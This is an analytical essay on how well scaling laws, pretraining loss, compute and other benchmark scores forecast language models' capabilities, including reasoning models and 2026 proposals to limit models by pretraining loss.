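Errors are larger across ordinary published models. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025) collected 485 models and fitted over 1,000 scaling laws. They concluded that the lowest error forecasters can typically achieve is about 4%. Part of this is unavoidable, because retraining the same model from a different random start can change the loss by up to 3.5%. Errors also tend to grow with the distance of the extrapolation. When they forecast the loss of the largest OPT model, which has 175 billion parameters, using size constants from another model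 family, the error was 37% using models of up to 8.7 billion parameters, 25% using models of up to 13 billion, and 15% using models of up to 30 billion.

Poor tuning adds another error. Before each run, a developer chooses hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and the batch size, and a bad choice raises the loss. Lourie and colleagues fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models of up to 268 million, varying how many settings they tried at each size:

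| Settings tried per size | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | No visible scaling law |
| 16 | Too noisy to estimate a law |
| 64 | A visible law that extrapolates poorly |
| 256 | An accurate law |

Small models need the longest search for good settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best possible loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. With four random tries, the chance of finding at least one such setting is $1-0.921^4$, or 28%, for the smaller model and 73% for the larger. A setting within this margin can still be much worse than the best, since 0.1 bits per character is about 0.3 nats for a token of 4.3 characters.

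If the developer tries only a few settings, the losses tend to be too high, and more so for small models than for large ones. The fitted law is then too steep, and the forecast for the next model is too optimistic. Trying more settings on the small models takes relatively little compute. If the amount of training text grows in proportion to model size, one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

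Extrapolating far beyond the data is still risky, even with good tuning. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to separate samples of 128 runs at each size, the fits agreed near the data but gave very different irreducible losses.

### From an error in loss to an error in score

How much a wrong loss matters depends on the steepness of the second curve. Differentiating the sigmoid in log loss, where $s$ sets the steepness, gives

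$$\Delta a \approx -s\,a(1-a)\,\frac{\Delta L}{L}$$

An error in the loss shifts the predicted accuracy most at the midpoint of the curve, where $a(1-a)=\tfrac14$. For a gentle curve with $s=3.5$, a 2% error in the loss shifts the predicted accuracy there by $3.5\times0.25\times2$, or about 2 points. For a steep curve with $s=30$, the same error shifts it by 15 points.

To raise normalised accuracy from 10% to 90%, the loss must fall by more than two-thirds if $s=3.5$, but by only 14% if $s=30$. Steep curves are realistic for modern models, whose losses are close together. If the difference between Gopher's and Chinchilla's predicted losses (2.000 and 1.974 nats) explained the whole difference in their MMLU scores, $s$ would be about 31.

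The table shows the error, in points of normalised accuracy, that results when the projected loss is too low. The errors are calculated with the full sigmoid for a task at the curve's midpoint. The first two rows correspond to the best loss forecasts for Delphi and for the models of Gadre and colleagues, and the last row corresponds to the typical best case of Choshen and colleagues.

| Error in the loss | $s=3.5$ | $s=10$ | $s=30$ |
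|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.7% | 0.6 | 1.8 | 5.2 |
| 2% | 1.8 | 5.0 | 14.7 |
| 4% | 3.6 | 10.1 | 27.3 |

At an accuracy of 90%, $a(1-a)$ is 0.09, so a small error in loss changes the predicted accuracy only about a third as much as it would at 50%. This is another reason why GPT-4's results on nearly solved benchmarks were a weak test of the method. The same error in loss would have caused a much larger error in the predicted score on a benchmark where accuracy was near 50% and rose steeply as loss fell.

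Even a perfect loss forecast can give the wrong benchmark score, because the curve that converts loss to score has its own error. Hu and colleagues tested a sigmoid using the true losses, and it still missed by 3.56 points on average. They also tried always predicting a task's average score in the training data, which uses no information about the model being forecast. Compared with this baseline, the sigmoid cut the error for small models from 6.6 points to 4.0 on HellaSwag, but only from 3.9 to 3.6 on MMLU and from 7.0 to 6.5 on BoolQ.

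The errors were about four times as large on unfamiliar model families as on repeat runs of familiar ones. The unfamiliar models differed in training text, size and sometimes architecture, so this test can't show which of these differences made the errors larger.

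## Is it better to fit scores directly to compute or to other benchmarks?

A forecast from loss uses two fitted curves, so errors in the first can compound in the second. The method also needs losses, which developers seldom publish. A forecaster can avoid using loss by fitting scores directly to training compute, or by predicting scores on one benchmark from scores on others.

### From compute straight to accuracy

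Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple tested the direct approach in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (December 2025). Their 130 training runs covered models from about 40 million to 17.6 billion parameters, trained on up to 357 billion tokens. The main mixture was 75% web text, 15% code and 10% mathematical reasoning. They scored the models on 12 benchmarks of general knowledge, language, mathematics and programming. For models with 20 tokens per parameter, they fitted each benchmark with

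$$-\ln a = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

where $a$ is normalised accuracy, $C$ is training compute, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants specific to the benchmark. Suppose a model scores 0.40 with $10^{21}$ operations and another scores 0.55 with $10^{22}$ (invented numbers). The values of $-\ln a$ are 0.92 and 0.60, so ten times the compute multiplies this quantity by 0.65. Another tenfold increase takes it to 0.39, which is an accuracy of 0.68.

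This is the same Gompertz curve in the logarithm of compute that Gadre and colleagues' exponential gives, if the ceiling is a perfect score. The two approaches can therefore use the same curve shape and differ only in how they find the constants. A forecast from general loss uses the loss law's $\alpha$ for every benchmark, while the direct fit estimates $\alpha$ separately for each one.

Keeping the ratio at 20 avoids the bias in plots of the GPT-3 scores against size, without any need for loss. Krajewski and colleagues also trained models at other ratios, from 10 to 160, and extended the formula to cover them:

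$$-\ln a = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

This is the Chinchilla law with $-\ln a$ in place of loss and no irreducible term. They fitted it without the largest runs or any run at 160 tokens per parameter, and its predictions for those runs were off by 1.8 percentage points on average.

The constants in this formula also provide a test of whether scores depend only on loss. If scores depended only on loss, the split between parameters and tokens that gives the lowest loss would also give the best score on every benchmark. But at $10^{22}$ operations, the published constants imply a best ratio of about 4 tokens per parameter for ARC Easy and 26 for HellaSwag. This is weak evidence that scores don't depend only on loss, because the constants were published without error margins and the team trained no models with a ratio as low as 4.

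### Direct and two-step forecasts compared

Krajewski and colleagues compared the methods by fitting each one to runs with up to $6\times10^{21}$ operations and predicting the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Their two-step forecasts used task loss.

| Method | Average relative error | Average error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Power law in compute | 2.0% | 1.5 |
| Broken power law in compute | 2.7% | 2.0 |
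| Two-step, straight line from loss to accuracy | 6.7% | 4.4 |
| Two-step, sigmoid from loss to accuracy | 6.4% | 4.7 |

The worse two-step results have been attributed to compounding errors. The simple power law also has only two constants to fit, which helps with limited data, but having fewer constants can't be the whole explanation, because the broken power law has six and still beat both two-step methods. Loss and accuracy looked very closely related within the data. For HellaSwag, a sigmoid in the loss on C4 explained 99.97% of the variance in accuracy. So a good fit to existing models did not guarantee a good forecast.

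The direct fit has the same trouble with maximum scores as the curves fitted to loss. Adding a fitted maximum cut the relative error on HellaSwag from 3.7% to 1.0%, and the fitted maximum of 91% was plausible. On WebQS, a set of factual questions where even the best models scored far below 100%, the fitted maximum was 51%, which Krajewski and colleagues considered unlikely.

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found the opposite ranking of methods. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to about 1 billion parameters, on 25 different mixtures of text, then predicted the largest models' scores from the smaller models. Direct fits to compute had an average relative error of about 43%, compared with 6.5% for the standard two-step forecast.

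The difference probably comes from how each team fit scores directly. Krajewski and colleagues used a formula with two constants and included only runs that scored at least 5 points above guessing. Magnusson and colleagues included very small models and used a sigmoid with effectively five constants, fit to only 13 model sizes. Their two-step forecast could also use checkpoints from partway through training to fit the curve from loss to accuracy. Together, the results suggest that a direct fit needs a simple formula and models that can already do the task, though neither result shows that one approach is always better.

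Results on GSM8K show how much that last condition matters. Krajewski and colleagues forecast GSM8K scores with an average error of 5.6 points, using models that had trained on mathematical reasoning. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted an ordinary curve to the Delphi models, whose GSM8K scores hardly rose above the noise before $10^{22}$ operations. Their forecast for $10^{23}$ operations was 12 points too low, even when the fit included the $10^{22}$ models. Changing the training text can also remove the trend entirely. Apple's models trained only on C4 scored no better than chance in code and mathematics.

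### Forecasts from published models

An outside forecaster can't ask developers to keep the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed. Owen's back-tests for Epoch AI handled this by converting each model's parameters and tokens into "scaled compute", the compute that a compute-optimal model would need to reach the same loss. If the reducible loss of compute-optimal models is $\lambda C^{-\eta}$, then

$$C_{\text{scaled}} = \left(\frac{\lambda}{L-E}\right)^{1/\eta}$$

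where $L$ is the model's estimated loss and $E$ is the irreducible loss. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, GPT-3's $3.15\times10^{23}$ operations become about $1.9\times10^{23}$. The smallest GPT-3 model used $2.3\times10^{20}$ but is worth only about $4\times10^{19}$, because it was so heavily overtrained.

The forecast plotted against scaled compute is still made from estimated loss, with only the axis relabelled, so its average error of 6 points on overall scores is not evidence for fitting scores directly to compute. The error grew gradually as the forecast reached further ahead. Individual BIG-bench tasks were harder to predict, but the forecasts still beat both chance and a task's average past score.

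Epoch AI also extrapolated the BIG-bench trend. It estimated that models would reach the human-level score of 80% at around $6\times10^{25}$ operations of scaled compute, with about a 90% chance of reaching it by $5\times10^{26}$. The roughly eightfold gap between those figures suggests how imprecise a compute forecast is, even when the overall score follows a fairly smooth curve.

### From other benchmarks

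Estimated loss ignores differences between developers in data quality and training methods. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), replaced it with measures of ability extracted from benchmark scores. Their method, called an observational scaling law because it uses existing models instead of new training runs, works as follows:

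1. Collect the scores of many public models on the same standard benchmarks.
2. Use principal component analysis to find a few weighted sums of the scores that account for most of the differences between models.
3. Fit a sigmoid from these components to the score on the benchmark of interest.
4. For a model that nobody has trained yet, estimate its components by extending the trend for its family.

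With $S_m$ for the components of model $m$, and $C_m$ for its training compute, steps 3 and 4 are

$$\ln\frac{a_m}{1-a_m} \approx w\cdot S_m + c, \qquad S_m \approx \theta_f\log C_m + \nu_f$$

The weights $w$ and constant $c$ are the same for every developer's models. Only $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$, which describe how efficiently a family turns compute into ability, differ between families.

Ruan and colleagues applied this to 77 base models from 21 families. One component, roughly an average of all the benchmarks, explained nearly 80% of the variance. Adding a second component that emphasised mathematics and code, and a third that emphasised programming, brought the total to about 97%. Within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, but the rate differed between families. A tenfold increase in compute raised it by 0.52 in the Llama 2 family and by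 0.13 in OPT.

These lines can be used to compare families in units of compute without knowing any model's loss. At $10^{24}$ operations, the fitted line for Falcon, a family of open models from Abu Dhabi, gives 0.43 on the general component. The Llama 2 line reaches that value at about $3.9\times10^{23}$. So if a benchmark depended only on general ability, a Falcon model would need about 2.5 times as much compute as a Llama 2 model to get the same score.

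Ruan and colleagues report that the method predicted sudden-looking improvements using only models weaker than Llama 2 7B. It also used models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict GPT-4's performance as an agent, a program that carries out tasks in several steps. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), these laws have the same logistic form as Owen's and predict more accurately than laws based on compute or parameter count. Some advantage is to be expected when the models come from many families, since compute alone doesn't account for how well each family uses it.

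But predicting GPT-4's agent score from its other scores is only possible once GPT-4 has been trained. For an untrained model, the forecaster must first project the components from compute and then convert them into a score, and errors can compound across the two steps, as they do when forecasting from loss. The projection also needs several models from the same family with similar training recipes. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) combines family differences and shared abilities in a single statistical model, but a completely new family still has no earlier models to fit.

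The method also needs a nearly complete table of scores. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) notes that Ruan and colleagues' tables were missing under 5% of their entries and had at least ten scores for each benchmark used in fitting. Its own public table covers 84 models and 133 benchmarks but is missing 76.7% of its entries, and some benchmarks have scores for only two models. A method designed to fill such gaps did better on this table. The paper still recommends observational scaling laws for predicting a stronger model's scores from those of weaker models, which is what forecasters usually want to do.

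### The best score at a given compute

Developers rarely release a model without post-training, and models built on equally expensive base models can get very different scores. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, therefore estimated the score that good post-training can reach for a given amount of pretraining compute. Using about 5,000 existing evaluations and over 2,000 new ones, they fitted a sigmoid that 98% of models should fall below:

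$$q(C) = y_0 + \frac{h}{1+e^{-(k\log_{10}C+m)}}$$

Here $y_0$ is the floor, $y_0+h$ is the ceiling, and $k$ and $m$ set the slope and position. At $10^{24}$ operations, the curve gives 83% on IFEval, which tests instruction following; 56% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU; and 54% on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the curves hold for later models by fitting them to models from one period and checking them against models from the next. They did this three times, covering models up to March 2025. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On MATH, and to a lesser extent IFEval, too many newer models scored above it. Models released up to March 2026 also mostly scored below the older curves, and the main exceptions were again in mathematics.

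In a separate fit by model size, the estimated best score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% on MATH, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, between the earliest and latest dates in the data. Part of this rise may come from longer pretraining, which adds compute without adding parameters. But on MATH, the estimated best score at a given amount of compute also rose, so more compute can't explain all of the gain. The 54% at $10^{24}$ operations comes from a fit that pools the periods, so it is a poor guide to what a new model can do.

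These tests show that the curves are stable over time, but they don't show accuracy at larger scales, because Zhang and colleagues compared periods only where their ranges of compute overlapped. Compute also helped less than the smooth curves suggest: on newer models, a flat line that ignored it missed the intended share by 3.6 percentage points, while the sigmoid missed by 2.2. The curve describes the best few models at each level of compute, so a developer with ordinary post-training should expect a lower score.

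Zhang and colleagues also extracted components from their scores, and only the general component rose clearly with compute. Ruan and colleagues had found that the lesser components generally rose with compute too, but within families of base models. Compute seems to predict little besides general ability when the models come from many developers and have had many kinds of post-training.

### Choosing training text

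A developer often only needs to know which of several mixtures of training text will produce the best large model, not its exact score. Magnusson and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the mixture, training all their models on 100 tokens per parameter. The simple method is to train one small model on each mixture and pick the mixture whose model scores highest. The alternative is to train models of several sizes on each mixture, make a two-step forecast for the largest size, and pick the mixture with the highest forecast.

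Ranking the 25 mixtures by the performance of models with 150 million parameters identified the better mixture in about 80% of the 300 pairs, using roughly 2% of the compute of the billion-parameter models. None of eight forecasting methods made more correct choices for the same compute.

This may be because the standard two-step forecast had an average error of 3.1 points, which is large compared with the difference between similar mixtures. If each forecast had an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3 points, a developer would pick the better of two mixtures that differ by 2 points only 68% of the time. Errors shared by both forecasts would distort the choice less. Ranking at one size still misses mixtures that start badly and later overtake the others. Magnusson and colleagues often saw trends cross, though some of the crossings may have been noise.

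Small experiments worked better with a continuous measure. When Magnusson and colleagues ranked small models by the probability they gave to correct answers, over 80% of the resulting choices of training text were right on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two programming tests, using 0.01% of the target model's compute. The measure did not help on two mathematics tests. So likelihood, which is closely related to task loss, can help choose training text even when the full two-step forecast is not useful. However, the largest models had only about a billion parameters, and trends have more chance to cross when extrapolated further.

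### Choosing a method

A developer with a series of models that already score above chance can reasonably start by fitting scores directly to compute, especially for a short extrapolation. Loss is more useful when the developer can use older, stronger models to fit the upper part of the loss-to-accuracy curve, as Meta did for Llama 3. Outsiders usually have to rely on estimated loss or on other benchmark scores.

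| Method | Data needed | What it holds fixed | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step forecast from loss | Losses and scores for a series of models or checkpoints | Training text, and the text used to measure loss | Steep curves, where small errors in loss become large errors in score |
| Direct fit to compute | Scores and compute for a series of models | Training text, recipe and tokens per parameter | Benchmarks on which small models score near chance |
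| Direct fit to parameters and tokens | Scores for models at several ratios of tokens to parameters | Training text and recipe | Near-chance scores, or too few different ratios |
| Scaled compute | Published parameters, token counts and scores | One loss law for all developers | Single tasks, and models with unusually good data or methods |
| Observational scaling law | Many models' scores on the same benchmarks, plus compute for an untrained model's family | The relation between general abilities and the target score | Sparse tables of scores, and new families |
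| Best score at a given compute | Scores of thousands of post-trained models, with estimated compute | The current standard of post-training | Fast-moving subjects such as mathematics, and forecasts for a particular model |
| Ranking at one small size | One small model for each candidate mixture | Model size and tokens per parameter | Mixtures whose order changes with scale; it also gives no score forecast |

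## Does pretraining loss still forecast ability in models trained to reason?

Forecasts from loss describe base models, which few people now use directly. After pretraining, developers train the model with reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts problems, often writing out long reasoning first, and training makes it more likely to repeat attempts that ended in a correct answer. The finished model also reasons before it answers a user, which takes extra compute each time. The 2020 method involved neither RL nor this reasoning before each answer.

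Pretraining loss does not capture the gains from RL or from written reasoning. Developers measure it on the base model using fixed text, so the model must assign a probability to each next token without reasoning first. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not depend on RL. Pachocki accepts that written reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

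Training a model to reason can raise its benchmark scores substantially without changing its pretraining loss. DeepSeek built V3 and R1 on the same base model, so their pretraining loss is identical, but it trained R1 to reason. On Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many benchmarks into one scale, V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024 and R1 scored 139.7 a month later. An updated R1 reached 142.0 in May 2025. For comparison, the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while the best score among non-reasoning models rose by 6.

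In early 2025, many people thought further pretraining would bring little improvement. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) described growing evidence that pretraining might be "hitting a wall" and noted that the major companies were turning to reasoning instead. Whether pretraining loss still forecasts ability became a more pressing question in November 2026, when Pachocki proposed that developers agree on shared limits defined partly by pretraining loss.

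### OpenAI's loss series

Pachocki published the losses of 13 OpenAI models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of held-out code from the company's codebase. The table gives eight of them. Most of the losses come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report that also gives scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

| Model | Trained to reason | Loss | ECI, Anthropic's version | ECI, Epoch AI |
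|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 0.99 | – | 113 |
| GPT-4 | No | 0.91 | – | 126 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.904 | 127 | 129 |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 0.876 | 137 | 138 |
| o1 | Yes | 0.904 | 142.5 | 143 |
| o3 | Yes | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Yes | 0.761 | 176.4 | – |
| Internal model, November 2026 | – | 0.732 | – | – |

If these losses are in nats per token, the typical probability assigned to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 48% for the internal model.

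Among the four models without reasoning training, those with lower loss score higher. The three reasoning models do not fit the same curve. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 18 points above GPT-4o on Epoch AI's index and 22 points above it on Anthropic's. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores about ten points lower. A limit based on loss alone would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, according to Kaplan's reply to OpenAI, as reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026).

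As a rough estimate, a straight line through Epoch AI's scores for the four non-reasoning models gives about 130 for o3 and 159 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Both forecasts are about 17 points too low, although Astra's actual score comes from Anthropic's version of the index. Adding 17 points would not correct the forecast for every reasoning model. GPT-5.2 scored 153, about 25 points above the line, and its loss was close to GPT-4's according to thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

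The blogger interprets the chart to mean that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from GPT-4.5. Raschka instead takes it to mean that pretraining never stopped improving but got less attention. He says pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets the model access it, and the harness (the software that lets a model use tools and carry out tasks) lets the model apply it. He is also fascinated by how well loss still tracks perceived real-world performance. Both interpretations fit the data, since loss changed little for almost three years and then fell quickly.

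### Matching abilities to losses afterwards

Pachocki thinks loss has several advantages over benchmarks. It summarises broad ability in one number, doesn't reach a ceiling as quickly, and is available before RL starts. It might also provide early signs of abilities nobody has tested for yet.

Pachocki says that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects "further transformative capabilities" at losses between about 0.68 and 0.70. Aubard (2026) points out in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* that Pachocki presents that range as an extrapolation and does not know which abilities might appear there. Pachocki also acknowledges that laboratories' losses are hard to compare if their test texts differ, that loss does not measure gains from reasoning, and that nobody knows the lowest possible loss on this code.

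Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where" on the chart. This is a fair criticism of the link between a loss of 0.76 and mathematics. Pachocki made the link after seeing the results, and the model he based it on had presumably also been trained to reason. Nobody has shown that a base model with the same loss and ordinary post-training could produce the same mathematics.

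The statement about 0.68 to 0.70 comes in advance, but it is too vague to test. To make it testable, a forecaster would have to name an ability and a loss range before anyone trained the model, and say what result would count as a failure. Finnveden's 2020 forecast came closer, because it gave the compute at which average benchmark scores should approach their maximum. Yudkowsky's objection applies to particular abilities, and it leaves open whether loss can forecast an average such as the ECI.

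The unknown irreducible loss also makes it hard to say how far away 0.68 is. If the irreducible loss on OpenAI's code is 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.68 halves the reducible loss, from 0.16 to 0.08. With the refitted Chinchilla exponents, that takes about 49 times as much compute. If the irreducible loss is 0.30, the reducible loss only has to fall from 0.46 to 0.38, which takes about three times as much. (The exponents come from DeepMind's text, so these figures are only illustrative.)

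### The acceleration in 2026

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the independent evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's losses by release date, leaving out the internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The exact ratio is uncertain because few models came out after that month, and 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10 times.

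Extending the earlier line from February to November 2026 would have overestimated GPT-6.2 Astra's loss by about 0.10, or 13%. The choice of line affects predicted dates even more. OpenAI would take about five months to go from Astra's loss of 0.761 to 0.70 at the recent pace, but nearly three years at the earlier pace.

A steady scaling law would not produce this acceleration. Suppose the reducible loss falls as $C^{-\eta}$ and compute grows by a constant factor $G$ each year. Then

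$$\frac{dL}{dt} = -\eta\,(\ln G)\,(L-E)$$

where $E$ is the irreducible loss. As $L$ approaches $E$, the yearly fall gets smaller. To make loss fall seven times as fast from the same starting point, $\ln G$ has to be seven times as large. A developer whose compute had been growing fourfold a year would need it to grow by a factor of $4^7$, or about 16,000.

Unless the acceleration is an artefact, something other than compute must have changed, because no developer can increase its compute that fast. Better algorithms or better training text would change the constants of the scaling law, so a law fitted to models trained with the old algorithms and text would predict too high a loss. Cotra and Denain discuss what further data would help explain the acceleration. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would show how much of the fall came from using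 more compute.

Evidence from Anthropic suggests that methods have improved. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations in training, often far fewer. Kaplan argues that algorithmic progress has been so fast that training compute is now a much worse guide to ability than loss is. The first step of a two-step forecast, from compute to loss, therefore needs an estimate of algorithmic progress as well as a scaling law. That estimate may be hard to make. Pachocki thinks AI could conceivably bring many pretraining advances in quick succession as soon as 2027, which would break the trend again.

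The curve of loss by release date may also reflect OpenAI's decisions about which models were worth running for customers, as well as research progress. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 in February 2025, similar to that of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. In between, OpenAI released models with higher losses, such as o3 and GPT-5.2.

### Is the acceleration a measurement artefact?

The philosopher Toby Ord raised two concerns about OpenAI's chart. One is that the test text is code. Developers have emphasized code more in recent training, so newer models could have improved more on code than on text in general. This concern is reasonable because changing the training text can shift the relationship between loss and scores.

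In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov measured the losses of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture. The three losses correlated strongly, and his main result hardly changed when he used one instead of another. But none of his models came from OpenAI, and a strong correlation across models doesn't rule out an extra improvement on code at OpenAI in 2026. OpenAI could settle this by publishing its models' losses on ordinary prose.

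Ord also worries that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, partly because OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out data. OpenAI also may not have corrected for the new tokeniser it introduced with GPT-4o. The new tokeniser has a larger vocabulary, so an uncorrected change would probably have raised GPT-4o's loss and hidden some progress since GPT-4. That would not explain the rapid fall in 2026 unless the tokeniser changed again.

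Anthropic's losses are a useful check because Anthropic measured them on its own data. Their units differ from OpenAI's, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. 机器之心 describes Anthropic's curve as clearly steeper in 2026, but its figures show a much weaker acceleration than OpenAI's:

| Period | Fall in loss | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 (March 2023) to Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 0.313 to 0.250 | 0.020 |
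| Mythos Preview to the best internal model (November 2026) | 0.250 to 0.225 | 0.043 |

Even with the best internal model included, loss has fallen only about twice as fast since April 2026 as it did on average before, and METR excluded the corresponding model from its fit for OpenAI. Loss fell less among released models, to 0.237 for Fable 5.2. Anthropic's data therefore support a faster fall in loss inside the laboratory, but they are weak evidence of a sevenfold acceleration among released models.

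METR's comparison with ability scores gives another reason for caution. According to 机器之心, METR found that the ECI had not accelerated nearly as much as the fall in OpenAI's loss. On the line through the four older OpenAI models, a fall in loss of 0.022 a year would correspond to a gain of about 4.5 ECI points a year, and a fall of 0.156 to about 32. Ivanov cites Epoch AI's trend for the best models as 16.6 points a year. Either the fall in loss on this code overstates the general improvement, or each further reduction in loss now adds fewer points. The published figures aren't enough to tell which.

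### A regression on loss and release date

Loss may still be useful in a forecast that treats progress after pretraining as a separate term. Ivanov estimated the size of that term from 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. These were all the reasoning models that had both an ECI score and an available base model, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did not fit on his machine.

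He measured each base model's loss on text from after all the models' knowledge cutoffs, adjusted it for the tokeniser, and fitted

$$\text{ECI} = c_0 - c_1 L_{\text{base}} + c_2 t$$

where $L_{\text{base}}$ is the base model's loss and $t$ is the release date of the post-trained model. The constant $c_2$ is the yearly gain at a fixed loss. Ivanov estimated it at 6.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0.

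Loss and date together account for 90% of the variance in scores ($R^2 = 0.90$). The typical error is about a third of the scores' standard deviation, or 1.6 points if the standard deviation is 5. The fit is close, but Ivanov measured it on the same 19 models that he used to estimate the constants. The models also vary widely in size, and it is easier to explain the gap between a model with 8 billion parameters and one with a trillion than between two rivals at the frontier. A stronger test would be to forecast the scores of models released after July 2026.

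### What the 52% means

Ivanov also applied Epoch AI's method for estimating the frontier trend to open-weight reasoning models alone. Their best score rose by 13.3 points a year. Dividing the two rates gives

$$\frac{6.9}{13.3} \approx 0.52$$

with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%. Imagine two open-weight reasoning models whose base models predict text equally well, released a year apart. The newer one should score about 6.9 points higher, a little over half of what the best open-weight score gains in that time. A forecaster who looked only at loss would expect no difference between them.

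Attributing 52% of progress to post-training and 48% to pretraining is only roughly right. The 6.9 comes from all 19 models, while the 13.3 comes from the models that set records, so the two rates do not describe quite the same thing. The date term also includes anything else that raised scores over time without lowering the loss. Better post-training is probably the largest part of it, but longer reasoning before each answer and benchmark questions leaking into training would also count.

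Ivanov tried several variations of the analysis, most of which changed the result little. Restricting the sample to one laboratory changed it more, but 52% stayed within the error bars in every variation. If the result also held for the leading closed models, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

Ivanov says the regression is far from certain to hold under a limit on pretraining loss. It describes a period when developers were free to improve both loss and post-training. Under a limit, they would put more effort into post-training and reasoning, and the gain at a fixed loss could then exceed 6.9 points a year. Kaplan expects the same response, with laboratories building on smaller base models and relying more on RL.

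The sample also leaves out the largest known gain at a fixed loss, which came from the switch from ordinary models to reasoning models, because all 19 models are reasoning models. OpenAI made that switch between GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3 in April 2025, and gained 18 points on Epoch AI's index with almost no change in loss, a faster rise than that of the frontier as a whole. Claude shows a similar gain. Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 all had a loss of 0.279 in Anthropic's units, but their scores on Anthropic's index rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5 in eight months. A forecast based on 6.9 points a year would have been much too low in both cases, and could be too low again if a new training method matters as much as reasoning did.

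### Models from one laboratory in the same months

Loss forecasts ability better when models have had similar post-training. Figures Anthropic published in December 2026 allow a small test of this, because they include losses and scores for several Claude models from a six-month period. All the scores are on Anthropic's version of the ECI.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Loss | ECI, Anthropic's version |
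|---|---|---|---|
| June | Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| August | Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| August | Internal model | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| September | Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| September | Internal model | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Autumn | Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| November | Internal model | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The August internal model had a lower loss and a higher score than Fable 5.1, and the same was true of the September internal model compared with Opus 5.5. These comparisons are more informative than the trend over the whole period, because similar post-training methods were probably available for models from the same month. The gaps in loss are almost equal, at 0.010 and 0.012, but the gaps in score differ widely, at 1.2 and 4.4 points.

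A straight line from loss to score, fitted to the first six models in the table, gives 184.8 for the November internal model, only 1.5 points below its actual score. This is encouraging for a forecast from loss alone, but the extrapolation is short and based on six points, and later models also had several more months of post-training work. The same table shows how such a forecast can fail, since the score rose by 4.7 points between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 while the loss fell by only 0.002.

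Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". The lower bound holds only if post-training is competent, since a poor RL stage can waste a good base model. The lack of an upper bound is a more serious problem for forecasters. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which has infinite loss on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable.

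Less extreme differences could arise in normal development. According to 机器之心, Kaplan warns that a developer could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, or add other training objectives, and get a higher measured loss but an equally strong final model. Developers might also move some next-token prediction into the RL stage. The loss at the end of pretraining would then not reflect everything the model had learned from text, and a forecaster would underestimate the finished model even after correctly allowing for reasoning.
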